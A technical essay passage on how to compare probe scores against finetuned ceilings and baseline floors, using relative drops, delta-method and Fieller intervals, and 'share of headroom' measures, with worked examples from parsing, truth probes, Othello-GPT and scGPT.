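For some metrics, such as log loss, lower is better. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a perfectly confident and correct model has a loss of zero. If the probe's loss is 0.60 and the ceiling's is 0.20, the absolute difference is +0.40 and the relative difference is +200 percent. Here a positive difference means the probe is worse, and the relative difference can grow without limit as the ceiling's loss approaches zero.

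For log loss, the absolute difference is easier to interpret. Suppose the ceiling has a loss of 0.20 and the probe a loss of 0.60, using natural logarithms. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels is then e^(−0.20), or 0.82, for the ceiling and e^(−0.60), or 0.55, for the probe. The ratio of the probe's mean to the ceiling's is e^(−0.40), or 0.67, so an absolute difference of 0.40 means that the probe typically gives the correct label about a third less probability than the ceiling does. Log loss also avoids the problem with exact match, because the losses for the decisions in a sentence add up instead of multiplying. Going from one decision to twenty multiplies both models' total losses by 20 and leaves the relative difference unchanged. But log loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its choices, so a finetuned model that is overconfident in its mistakes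 can have a higher loss than a probe that makes more of them.

Flipping the sign of log loss, so that higher is better, makes the relative difference misleading. The ceiling becomes −0.20 and the probe −0.60. Dividing their difference by the negative ceiling still gives +200 percent, which now looks like a large advantage for the probe even though the probe is worse.

A relative difference also needs a meaningful zero. AUROC, a common score for yes-or-no probes, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. If the ceiling scores 0.95 and the probe 0.80, the relative drop is 16 percent. Some researchers rescale AUROC to 2 × AUROC − 1, so that guessing scores zero. The scores then become 0.90 and 0.60, and the relative drop becomes 33 percent. Rescaling doubles every absolute difference, so their order stays the same,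 but it can change the order of the relative differences.

### How uncertain the ratio is

Each score depends on the random seed and on the sentences that happen to be in the test set. The usual way to estimate the resulting uncertainty in a ratio is the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two scores near their observed values. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a version for percentage changes in online experiments. For a probe and a ceiling it becomes

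Var(P/C) ≈ (1/C²) × [Var(P) + (P/C)² × Var(C) − 2 × (P/C) × Cov(P, C)]

where Var is a score's variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting 1 doesn't affect the variance, so the formula also applies to the relative difference. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) provides worked code for the general case.

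The middle term explains why, in the published results, RoBERTa-large's semantic shortfall on labelled exact match varies much less between seeds in relative terms than in absolute terms. The absolute shortfall is −46.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the relative shortfall is −94.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost all the variation between seeds is in the ceiling. The absolute difference includes all of the ceiling's variance, but the formula for the relative difference's variance multiplies it by (P/C)², which is about 0.003 here. The relative difference is stable mainly because the probe's score is close to zero.

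Wu and colleagues report standard deviations for the differences between probe and ceiling scores, so they evidently paired the runs by seed. Pairing reduces the uncertainty in the difference if the seed affects both models in a similar way, for instance by choosing the same subset of training sentences for both. It has no obvious effect in their results. For RoBERTa-base's labelled exact match on syntax, the probe and ceiling scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 if the runs were unrelated, and the published value is 0.8.

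A standard deviation across three seeds is also smaller than the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval. For RoBERTa-base on syntax, the relative difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an interval of about −14.2 ± 0.5 percent. This interval leaves out the variation from the choice of test sentences, which can be larger than the variation between seeds. RoBERTa-base's semantic probe gets about 44 of 1,410 sentences (3.1 percent) entirely right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds. In another sample of the same size, that count would typically differ by six or seven, or about half a point.

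A bootstrap can estimate this second source of variation. The researcher draws 1,410 sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, then scores both models on them and calculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval. Using the same sentences for both models preserves the pairing, so a draw with many hard sentences lowers both scores.

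A bootstrap for a score such as LAS should resample whole sentences rather than single words, because errors in the same sentence are related. Deng and colleagues discuss a formula for data in equal-sized groups: the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 20-word sentences and a correlation of 0.1, treating words as independent would underestimate the variance by a factor of 2.9. A bootstrap over seeds is less useful, since three runs are far too few. In Franz's simulations, bootstrap intervals were slightly too narrow even with samples of just under 15 pairs.

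### Small ceilings

The delta method works well when the ceiling is far from zero. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93 to 94 percent of the time with 20 observations, and about 95 percent of the time with 200 or more. If the ceiling is close to zero, even a large sample may be too small. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) reports cases where the intervals needed more than 100,000 observations to be reasonably accurate.

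Suppose a difficult task has a ceiling of 5 percent exact match, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the probe scores 2 percent, with a standard error of 1 point. The relative difference is −60 percent. It would be −33 percent if the true ceiling were one standard error lower, and −71 percent if it were one standard error higher. Assuming no covariance between the two scores, the delta method gives a 95 percent interval from −110 to −10 percent. Values below −100 percent are impossible because an exact match score can't be negative.

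Fieller's method, an older alternative, is safer. It keeps every ratio r for which P − rC does not differ significantly from zero. In this example, its interval for the relative difference runs from −99 to +107 percent, so the data are compatible with a probe that is almost useless and with one that is twice as good as the ceiling. If the ceiling is not significantly above zero, Fieller's interval is unbounded. Franz recommends the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value, and in this example it is 40 percent. Even the noisiest ceiling in Wu and colleagues' results easily meets this condition, since its standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 percent of its score.

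Franz also warns against averaging the ratios from individual runs. If three runs have ceilings of 9, 5 and 1 and the probe scores 2 each time, the ratios are 0.22, 0.40 and 2.00, and their average is 0.87. Dividing the average probe score by the average ceiling gives 0.40.

Error ratios have the opposite weakness, because their denominator approaches zero when the ceiling is nearly perfect. A probe that scores 95 makes 10 times as many errors as a ceiling that scores 99.5 and almost 17 times as many as one that scores 99.7.

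### Recovered accuracy

Research on truth probes, which try to separate true statements from false ones, uses a similar ratio with a different kind of ceiling. The question is whether a probe trained on one sort of statement, such as the locations of cities, also works on another, such as the sentiment of product reviews. *How well do truth probes generalise?* defines

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset

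and caps the result at 100 percent. The experiments used the language model Llama-2-13b-chat, 18 datasets, eight ways of training a probe and ten layers. For each dataset, the author trained a probe with every method on every layer, picked the best one on validation data and used its test accuracy as the ceiling. From layer 13 onwards, 36 percent of the probes recovered more than 80 percent of the accuracy, and the best one recovered 92.8 percent on average.

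The encoder is frozen in both the numerator and the denominator, so only the probe's training differs. Recovered accuracy therefore measures how well a probe transfers, and a low value does not mean that the vectors lack the information. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in a larger Llama model, some truth probes transferred badly between datasets, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

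A reader of the original report worried that a random probe would recover 100 percent. The author replied that a random probe would probably do poorly, because the denominator is always the best probe for that dataset. That is right, but a random probe would still recover something. On a dataset with two equally common answers, guessing recovers about 50 percent if the ceiling is 99.3, as it is for one of the 18 datasets, and would recover more than 80 percent if the ceiling were below 62.5. How impressive an 80 percent recovery is therefore depends on the ceilings. The author had checked them and found them sensible, but left them out of the report.

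A ratio can make a probe look passable when it is worse than guessing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained and tested on the same kind of data had an AUROC above 0.95, but one probe transferred to a different kind of data scored about 0.28, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Dividing 0.28 by 0.95 gives a recovery of 29 percent.

Other transfer studies also compare transferred probes with one trained on the target data. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) reports relative accuracy drops of 5 to 10 percent between two fact-checking datasets. If the original accuracy were 70 percent on balanced labels, a 10 percent relative drop would remove 7 of the 20 percentage points above guessing. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) lists each transferred probe's score and how far it is above or below the score of the probe trained on the target data.

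It is useful to list increases as well as decreases because a transferred probe can score higher than the supposed ceiling. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes directly on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and found that they generally did worse on MMLU than probes trained on simple factual statements. Capping the ratio at 100 percent would make such a result look like a tie. The cap would also lower averages. For example, recoveries of 110 and 80 percent average 95 percent without the cap and 90 percent with it.

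## Adding a floor to the ceiling

Suppose a probe scores 81 and its ceiling scores 90. The relative drop is 10 percent in any task. If the task has two equally common labels, guessing scores 50, so the probe gains 31 of the 40 points between guessing and the ceiling, or 77.5 percent. With ten equally common labels, guessing scores 10, and the same two scores put the probe 88.8 percent of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The relative drop misses this difference because it measures both scores from zero, which even a useless probe would normally beat.

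### The share of headroom recovered

If F is the floor, the headroom is C − F, the distance between the floor and the ceiling. The probe's position within it is

share of headroom recovered = (P − F) / (C − F)

The part that the probe fails to recover is a multiple of the relative drop:

1 − share = (C − P) / (C − F) = relative drop × C / (C − F)

With a floor of zero, the multiplier is 1 and the share is the probe's score divided by the ceiling's. The multiplier grows without limit as the floor approaches the ceiling. In the example, it is 90/40 = 2.25 for two labels, so the 10 percent drop becomes 22.5 percent of the headroom. For ten labels it is 90/80 = 1.125, and the drop becomes 11.2 percent.

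Unlike the relative difference, the share does not depend on where a metric has its zero, and it works for metrics where lower is better. With guessing as the floor, an AUROC of 0.80 under a ceiling of 0.95 gives a share of 67 percent, whether or not the scores are rescaled. If the log loss is 0.20 for the ceiling, 0.60 for the probe and 1.00 for the floor, the share is (−0.40)/(−0.80), or 50 percent, and flipping the signs does not change it. But a floor can't correct for the way exact match multiplies errors across a sentence, because it only shifts and stretches the scale.

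The share is undefined when the ceiling equals the floor. When the ceiling is above the floor, the share is negative if the probe scores below the floor and greater than one if it beats the ceiling. When the ceiling is below the floor, the denominator is negative, so a probe that scores worse than both gets a positive share. The three raw scores are therefore worth checking before the share.

When the headroom is small, the share is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. With a ceiling of 90, a floor of 85 and a probe score of 88, the probe recovers 60 percent of the headroom. Raising the floor by one point lowers that to 50 percent.

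### Chance, untrained encoders and simple inputs

A floor set at chance credits the probe with everything beyond guessing, while a floor set by an untrained encoder leaves only what pretraining adds. A floor based on simple input features, such as the spelling of a name, removes what those features can predict. The choice of floor can change the conclusion. Liang and colleagues probed for the relations between pairs of shapes in engineering sketches, and for whether a whole sketch has too few constraints, exactly enough or too many. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate classes. On the whole-sketch task, linear probes on eight pretrained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, against 0.333 for guessing. Untrained copies of the same models scored 0.676 to 0.690, so most of the gain over guessing did not depend on pretraining. Pretraining added more on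 pairs of shapes, where the untrained copies scored 0.475 to 0.546 and the pretrained models 0.678 to 0.720.

The table shows the shares for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, whose probes scored 0.717 on pairs and 0.728 on whole sketches. These tasks have no finetuned ceiling, so the shares use a perfect score of 1 instead. That is probably too high, since the models were given only the geometry and not the constraints.

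| Floor | Pairs: floor score | Pairs: share | Whole sketch: floor score | Whole sketch: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 68% | 0.333 | 59% |
| Linear classifier on the sketch's raw numbers | 0.372 | 55% | 0.384 | 56% |
| Untrained encoder | 0.531 | 40% | 0.681 | 15% |
| Boosted trees on the sketch's raw numbers | 0.697 | 7% | 0.695 | 11% |

The tasks look roughly equal with the first two floors. When the floor is the untrained encoder, pretraining clearly helps more with pairs. With the last floor, there is little left to explain in either task, and the order of the tasks reverses.

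The last row compares the probe with a stronger learner, since boosted trees combine many small decision trees and can learn patterns that a linear probe can't. It shows that the answers can be recovered from the input, but not that pretraining was useless. When Liang and colleagues trained on 400 labelled pairs, linear probes on three of the pretrained models scored 0.611 to 0.627, while boosted trees scored at most 0.484. A floor from simple inputs, like one from an untrained encoder, depends on the amount of labelled data.

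Liang and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, but they use two different floors. They subtract the untrained encoder's score from the pretrained one's, then divide by the distance from chance to a perfect score. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 21 percent for pairs and 7 percent for whole sketches. These figures are lower than the 40 and 15 percent in the table because the denominator also includes the distance from chance to the untrained encoder's score.

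### Semantic roles in models of four sizes

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* combines a finetuned ceiling with an untrained floor. The researchers trained four small language models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom by asking questions such as "Who took a walk?" about the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park". The model reads the question and then the sentence, and two learned vectors score each token as a possible start or end of the answer. F1 measures the overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one.

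For the ceiling, the researchers updated every weight in the model. For the frozen probe, they kept the pretrained transformer layers fixed. The floor was the same set-up with fixed random layers. They call the share of headroom recovered the normalised emergence score:

emergence = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

The table gives averages over five random seeds. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which are the stored vectors for the tokens and their positions.

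| | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers (floor) | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen pretrained layers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full finetuning (ceiling) | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Relative drop | 18% | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| Emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The smallest frozen model scores 82 percent of its ceiling, but random layers score 54 percent of that ceiling. If the random-layer score is the floor, the frozen model covers 60 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling.

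The raw scores show that larger models learn more about semantic roles from pretraining, even though their emergence scores are lower. As the models grow, the lead of the pretrained layers over the random ones rises from about 12 points to 19. The emergence score still falls because the further gain from finetuning, which raises the ceiling, grows faster, from 8 points to 21.

A more serious problem is that the token embeddings stayed trainable in the "frozen" condition, so it is not strictly a probe on frozen representations. The researchers left them trainable on purpose, because a special marker separates the question from the sentence and the models had never seen it used that way in pretraining. With fixed embeddings, the models might have failed just because of the format. But the smallest model has about 4 million parameters in its token embeddings and only 0.4 million in its frozen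 layers, so training could adapt the input vectors to suit the layers. The random condition had the same freedom, so the floor corrects for some of this, but pretrained layers may benefit more from adapted inputs than random layers do.

The researchers also ran a stricter version in which the marker's embedding was the only trainable one.

| | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
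|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Pretrained layers | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

Only the differences for the two larger models are statistically significant. Against the same finetuned ceiling, the largest model now recovers about 10 percent of the headroom instead of 47 percent. The 47 percent figure is probably too high, but 10 percent may be too low. The researchers argue that a single trainable vector is a bottleneck for the two smaller models, and if it also limits the larger ones, the 10 percent figure is an underestimate.

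They also trained probes on individual layers before any training on the task, and these scored between 10 and 26. Each probe had only 500 training examples, so these scores are not comparable with the floors in the tables.

### Parsing across languages

Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, ran a similar three-way comparison on parsing. They tested each encoder with random weights, with frozen pretrained weights and with full finetuning, using 13 languages for dependency trees and 10 for phrase structure. They tested four encoders: mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT), XLM-RoBERTa, and two versions of CANINE, which reads text one character at a time. They gave each word a label describing part of the tree around it, so a single linear layer could predict a whole parse.

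They summarise the results as error reductions. The error reduction from the frozen score to the finetuned one is the share of the probe's errors that finetuning removes. The error reduction from the untrained score, F, to the frozen score, P, is (P − F) / (100 − F), which is a share of headroom with a perfect score as the ceiling. Replacing 100 with the finetuned score gives the share under a finetuned ceiling. The table compares these measures for mBERT on four languages, using LAS and one of the three ways of encoding trees as labels.

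| | Bulgarian | Vietnamese | K'iche' | Guajajara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In mBERT's pretraining data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Untrained | 20.8 | 14.7 | 45.2 | 31.8 |
| Frozen | 63.4 | 37.4 | 51.0 | 30.9 |
| Finetuned | 90.4 | 58.5 | 69.2 | 46.6 |
| Relative drop | 30% | 36% | 26% | 34% |
| Error reduction, untrained to frozen | 54% | 27% | 11% | −1% |
| Share of headroom, finetuned ceiling | 61% | 52% | 24% | −6% |

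The K'iche' probe has the smallest relative drop from its ceiling, even though mBERT's pretraining data did not include K'iche'. The K'iche' floor is also very high, and the probe recovers only 24 percent of the headroom between floor and ceiling, compared with 61 percent for Bulgarian. The Guajajara probe has a smaller relative drop than the Vietnamese one but scores below its own floor.

The ceiling matters too. Against a perfect score, the result for Vietnamese is half that for Bulgarian. But finetuned mBERT reaches only 58.5 on Vietnamese, and with that as the ceiling, the two results are much closer.

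Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that having a language in the pretraining data matters more than having many labelled sentences. Ancient Greek has the largest of their dependency datasets, with 13,919 sentences, but is missing from the pretraining data. On Ancient Greek, frozen mBERT reduces error by 18 percent relative to untrained mBERT.

The same study contains an example of a meaningless share. On K'iche', one version of CANINE scored 47.4 with random weights, 25.7 with frozen pretrained weights and 22.8 after finetuning. The formula gives (25.7 − 47.4) / (22.8 − 47.4), or 88 percent, which is higher than any share in the table, even though the pretrained encoder did far worse than random weights both before and after finetuning. Averaged over the 13 languages, this version of CANINE also scored higher untrained (18.9) than frozen (13.9), so an untrained encoder does not always set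 a lower limit.

Using an untrained floor seems unlikely to reverse the ranking of syntax and semantics in Wu and colleagues' results. Their relative differences in effect use a floor of zero, which means that RoBERTa-base recovers 86 percent of the headroom on syntax and 75 percent on semantics. Even if the semantic floor were zero, the syntactic floor would have to be about 41 LAS for the two shares to be equal. In the languages that pretraining covered, no untrained encoder in the multilingual study scored above 28. This comparison is only suggestive because the parsers and datasets differ.

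### A ceiling from the full input

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a different pair of reference points, both defined by what is predictable from the input. The researcher first declares a set of simple inputs, O, which is part of the full input, I. For a numerical target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T) is the variance of the target, Var(T | O) is the variance that remains once O is known, and E is the average over all inputs. The floor is the best possible R² (the proportion of the target's variance that the predictions explain) from the simple inputs alone. The ceiling is the best possible R² from everything the encoder receives. No probe on the encoder's vectors can exceed it. The formula for the share of headroom recovered is the same as before.

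Garg sets this ceiling without a finetuned model. If Garg generated the data, he can compute the exact value by numerical integration. Otherwise, Garg trains ridge regression, boosted trees and a small neural network on features of the full input, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses its test score as the ceiling. The floor comes from the same procedure applied to the simple inputs. Underestimating either the ceiling or the floor makes the share too high.

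One application is scGPT, a model pretrained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The measured activity of a gene varies between cells partly because of real biological differences and partly because of technical noise, which is lower in cells that the laboratory sequenced more deeply. The target is the total precision of a gene's measurements:

T = log Σ 1 / (1/dᵢ + b)

where dᵢ is the sequencing depth for the gene in cell i and b measures the biological variation. The depths are known, but b must be inferred from the observed counts. Garg therefore uses the depths alone for the floor, and the depths and counts together for the ceiling. Since the true b is unknown in real data, Garg estimates it from half of the cells and takes the inputs from the other half, so that the ceiling can't simply recalculate its own target.

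| Dataset | Floor | Probe on scGPT | Ceiling | Relative drop | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 16% | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 41% | 52% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 60% | 28% |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 49% | 47% |

The first two datasets have the same ceiling but raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57, so their relative drops are far apart. Their floors also differ, because depth alone predicts most of the target in the first dataset but little of it in the second. scGPT recovers 57 and 52 percent of the headroom between floor and ceiling, and these shares are nearly equal given standard deviations of 3 points across seeds. The shares may be slightly low in every dataset, because Garg compressed scGPT's vectors to 64 numbers before probing them but used all of the features for the floor and ceiling.

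The formula for T also shows two ways headroom can disappear. If technical noise is much larger than b, the target hardly depends on b, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If the counts are too sparse to reveal b, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Both the floor and the ceiling can therefore move when the data change, and Garg uses this to explain a drop in probe scores under a distribution shift.

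### Published probes with a text-only floor

Garg also recalculated the results of four published studies of language models, using floors that don't require a language model. Most of these floors come from classifiers or regressors trained on n-grams, which are short sequences of characters or words in the input. For these probes, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, a perfect score, again without using a finetuned model. Garg had no good way to estimate the ceiling, because working out a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. Garg treats the shares as approximate because a ceiling that is too high makes a positive share too low, and a floor that a better text classifier could beat makes it too high.

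In the first study, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places from the vectors of Llama-2 models. Sequences of two to four characters from the place names predict the coordinates surprisingly well on their own, since a name may include a state, a borough or a street number.

| Places | Floor from spelling (R²) | Probe, 7 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters | Shares of headroom |
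|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |

The claim holds up well for the world and the United States. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the floor's confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's is below it, so these results don't provide evidence of an internal city map. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for dates, where the floors vary as much as they do for places. The 70-billion-parameter model recovers 86 percent of the headroom for the release dates of films, songs and books, but 54 percent for news headlines.

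The second study concerns Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. The probes test whether the network's vectors represent the current board, including the flips. The moves determine the board completely, so the correct ceiling is 1. Garg used three floors, each with more information than the last, and retrained the probes.

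| Information in the floor | Floor accuracy | Linear probe, black or white (0.74) | Nonlinear probe, black or white (0.89) | Linear probe, mine or theirs (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who played on each square, and when | 0.80–0.81 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The richest floor includes all the information about where players put their discs but ignores flips. A linear probe that labels each square black, white or empty scores below this floor, though well above the 0.46 that guessing would score. With labels relative to the player whose turn it is, the linear probe recovers 92 percent of the headroom. This is good evidence that the network represents the effect of the flips, in a form that a linear probe can read only with the right labels.

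Vectors that score below the floor may still contain something the simple inputs lack, even if they have lost some of the simple information. To check, Garg gave a linear probe both the simple inputs and the network's vectors, a method known as conditional probing. For the black-or-white labels, adding the vectors changed accuracy by −0.001, so they added nothing that a linear probe could use. For the relative labels, adding them raised accuracy by 0.18.

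In the third study, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording predicts truth little better than guessing, but on two datasets of number comparisons it predicts 97 and 99 percent of the labels, so high probe accuracy on those two means little. Transfer between datasets is more convincing. An n-gram classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 0.97, which is 94 percent of the headroom.

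For two other transfers, Garg does not calculate a share because the floor is far below chance. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, since the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. One of the published probes scored 0.07 on the same transfer. With a floor of 0.00, the formula would give that probe a share of 7 percent, even though guessing would have scored 0.50.

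The last study, by Chen and colleagues, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama-2 chat model. The reading probes, which take their vectors after a prompt that asks about the user, have published accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The floor, from n-grams in the conversations, is 0.92 to 0.98, and every reading probe is within its floor's confidence interval. The control probes, which the researchers used to steer the model, score 0.91 to 0.96, below the floor for every attribute. The floor and ceiling are so close that the shares are very unstable, and the raw scores are a better comparison. For age, the reading probe scores 0.98 and the control probe 0.96, but their shares are 11 and −78 percent.

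Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text was full of clues to those attributes. N-gram classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on the Llama model's, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote them. The Llama model may still represent its users' attributes, but showing that would require conversations whose wording does not reveal them.

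## What a finetuned score does and does not bound

A finetuned model's score is a lower bound on the attainable score. If the model scores 95, some predictor that sees the whole input can score at least 95, and a better one may exist. Despite the name "ceiling", a probe can score higher than the finetuned model, and some do.

### Four scores and their order

Comparing a probe with its ceiling involves four scores:

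- P is the probe's score.
- B is the best score that any decoder could get from the frozen representation. A decoder is any function that turns the encoder's vectors into predictions, however complicated.
- C is the ceiling model's score.
- A is the attainable score, the best that any predictor could get from the full input.

A researcher normally measures P and C and knows neither B nor A. If higher scores are better, and each score is an average over all possible inputs rather than over one test set, then

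P ≤ B ≤ A and C ≤ A.

The probe is a decoder, so P cannot exceed B. A frozen encoder computes its vector H from the input X alone, so H = Φ(X) for a fixed function Φ. For any decoder g, the prediction g(H) equals g(Φ(X)), which is a function of the input, so B cannot exceed A. The finetuned model is also a function of the input, so C cannot exceed A either. On a finite test set, any of these inequalities can fail by chance.

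For R², A is Garg's full-input ceiling. Garg proves that no probe can exceed it, using the fact that the target's average value given the full input has the lowest squared error of any prediction. The result holds for any representation of the input, from a trained or untrained encoder. The data-processing inequality is a similar result in information theory. It applies to mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Because H is computed from X, it can't have more mutual information with a label than X has.

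The attainable score can be far from perfect. Garg calculated it exactly for small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies. The target depends on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the reported results reveal only in part. The attainable R² was 0.82, and probes on the largest model reached 0.64. When Garg changed the data so that sampling noise dominated, the probes' score fell to 0.40, but it was closer to the attainable score, which fell to 0.47.

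No general rule says whether B or C is higher. The gap between probe and ceiling has two parts:

C − P = (B − P) + (C − B)

P is the probe's score, B is the best score any decoder could get from the same frozen vectors, and C is the finetuned model's score. B − P measures what the probe fails to extract from the vectors and is never negative, but C − B can be positive or negative.

### Two encoders with the same gap

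Suppose each input consists of two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task is to predict their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An intact encoder outputs the vector (a, b). A lossy encoder has a weight of zero on b, so it outputs (a, 0). The ceiling model has a hidden layer on top of the encoder, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, and its training succeeds.

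| Accuracy | Intact encoder | Lossy encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (P) | 50 | 50 |
| Best decoder of the frozen vectors (B) | 100 | 50 |
| Finetuned model (C) | 100 | 100 |
| Attainable from the input (A) | 100 | 100 |

The gap is 50 points with both encoders. With the intact encoder, the whole gap is B − P, because the vectors contain everything the task needs. With the lossy encoder, the whole gap is C − B, because the vectors contain no information about the answer and finetuning has to recover the second bit from the input.

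The linear probe fails on the intact encoder because the two classes have the same average vector. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do (0, 0) and (1, 1). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting concepts from representations, proves that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss, including log loss. With a convex loss, replacing a class's varied outputs with their average never raises the average loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the output at the class's mean vector, which here is the same for both classes. Giving every input this one output therefore does at least as well, and the best constant output assigns each answer a probability of 0.5.

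The result is about loss, and other metrics can behave differently. A linear rule chosen for accuracy alone gets three of the four inputs right by answering 1 unless both bits are 0. Every linear rule in this example has an AUROC of 0.5, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal average scores for the two classes do not guarantee this in general. If the positive class always scores 0, and the negative class scores −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67.

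A researcher needs a stronger decoder on the same frozen vectors to tell the two encoders apart. A probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), whose sum is the exclusive or. It would score 100 on the intact encoder and 50 on the lossy one. Any decoder's score is a lower bound on B, so a high score from such a probe shows that the property is present in the vectors, but a low score is weaker evidence of its absence because a still stronger decoder might succeed. To prove that the property is missing, one would have to find inputs that need different answers but have identical vectors, as (0, 0) and (0, 1) do in the lossy encoder.

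Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, is a real case similar to the intact encoder. A disc's colour is the exclusive or of whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. This fits the probes' scores, since a linear probe predicts ownership almost perfectly but does much worse on colour, where a nonlinear probe does considerably better. A large part of the linear probe's shortfall on colour therefore comes from the probe.

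The gap can also be zero when the probe misses information that the frozen vectors contain. Suppose the training data for the intact encoder never include the input (1, 1). The linear probe and the finetuned model may then both learn to answer 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. Each scores 75 on the full range of inputs, so the gap is zero, although a better decoder of the frozen vectors could score 100. Here B − P is 25 and C − B is −25.

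### Is the ceiling a proxy for the best performance?

Wu and colleagues call the ceiling a proxy for the best performance possible with the pretrained representations. If this means the frozen vectors, they want to estimate B, and C can be above or below it. Finetuning changes the vectors. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared probes on BERT before and after finetuning. Finetuning on dependency parsing raised probe scores by about 4 percent on labelling phrases and lowered them on more semantic tasks, such as deciding which expressions refer to the same thing. After finetuning on question answering or entailment, most scores dropped by only 0.5 to 2 percent. Most of the linguistic information evidently survives finetuning, but a ceiling model for parsing uses vectors that finetuning has made better suited to syntax.

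Calling a finetuned score a ceiling is more accurate if "ceiling" means the best performance available when training starts from the pretrained weights. Even then, the score also depends on the architecture and the labelled data.

The architecture can impose a limit that finetuning doesn't remove. In many language models, the vector at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector at "Love" is then identical in "Love is blind" and "Love your neighbour", although the word is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. A finetuned model that tags each word from its own vector can't distinguish the two. Both B and C are therefore below A for this task, and you can't detect that shortfall from the gap between P and C.

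A finetuned model's score can depend more on the labelled data than on the pretrained weights. Dozat and Manning's parsers scored close to Wu and colleagues' ceilings without a pretrained encoder. But they differed from the ceiling models in architecture and inputs, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of how much of the ceiling comes from the labels.

### Training the same network from random weights

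A cleaner control trains the ceiling model's architecture from random weights, with the same classifier on top and the same labelled data. The difference between C and this from-scratch score estimates how much the pretrained weights contribute as a starting point. This control differs from the untrained-encoder floor, which keeps the random weights frozen and trains only the probe.

Suppose the probe scores 80 and the finetuned model, which sets the ceiling, scores 95. If the same network scores 94 when trained from scratch on the same labelled data, pretraining adds very little to the ceiling, so the 15-point gap shouldn't be read as knowledge that the pretrained model has but the probe can't reach. If it scores only 60 from scratch, pretraining clearly raises the ceiling. The pretrained model may already encode the property, or it may only have more general features from which finetuning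 can learn the property quickly.

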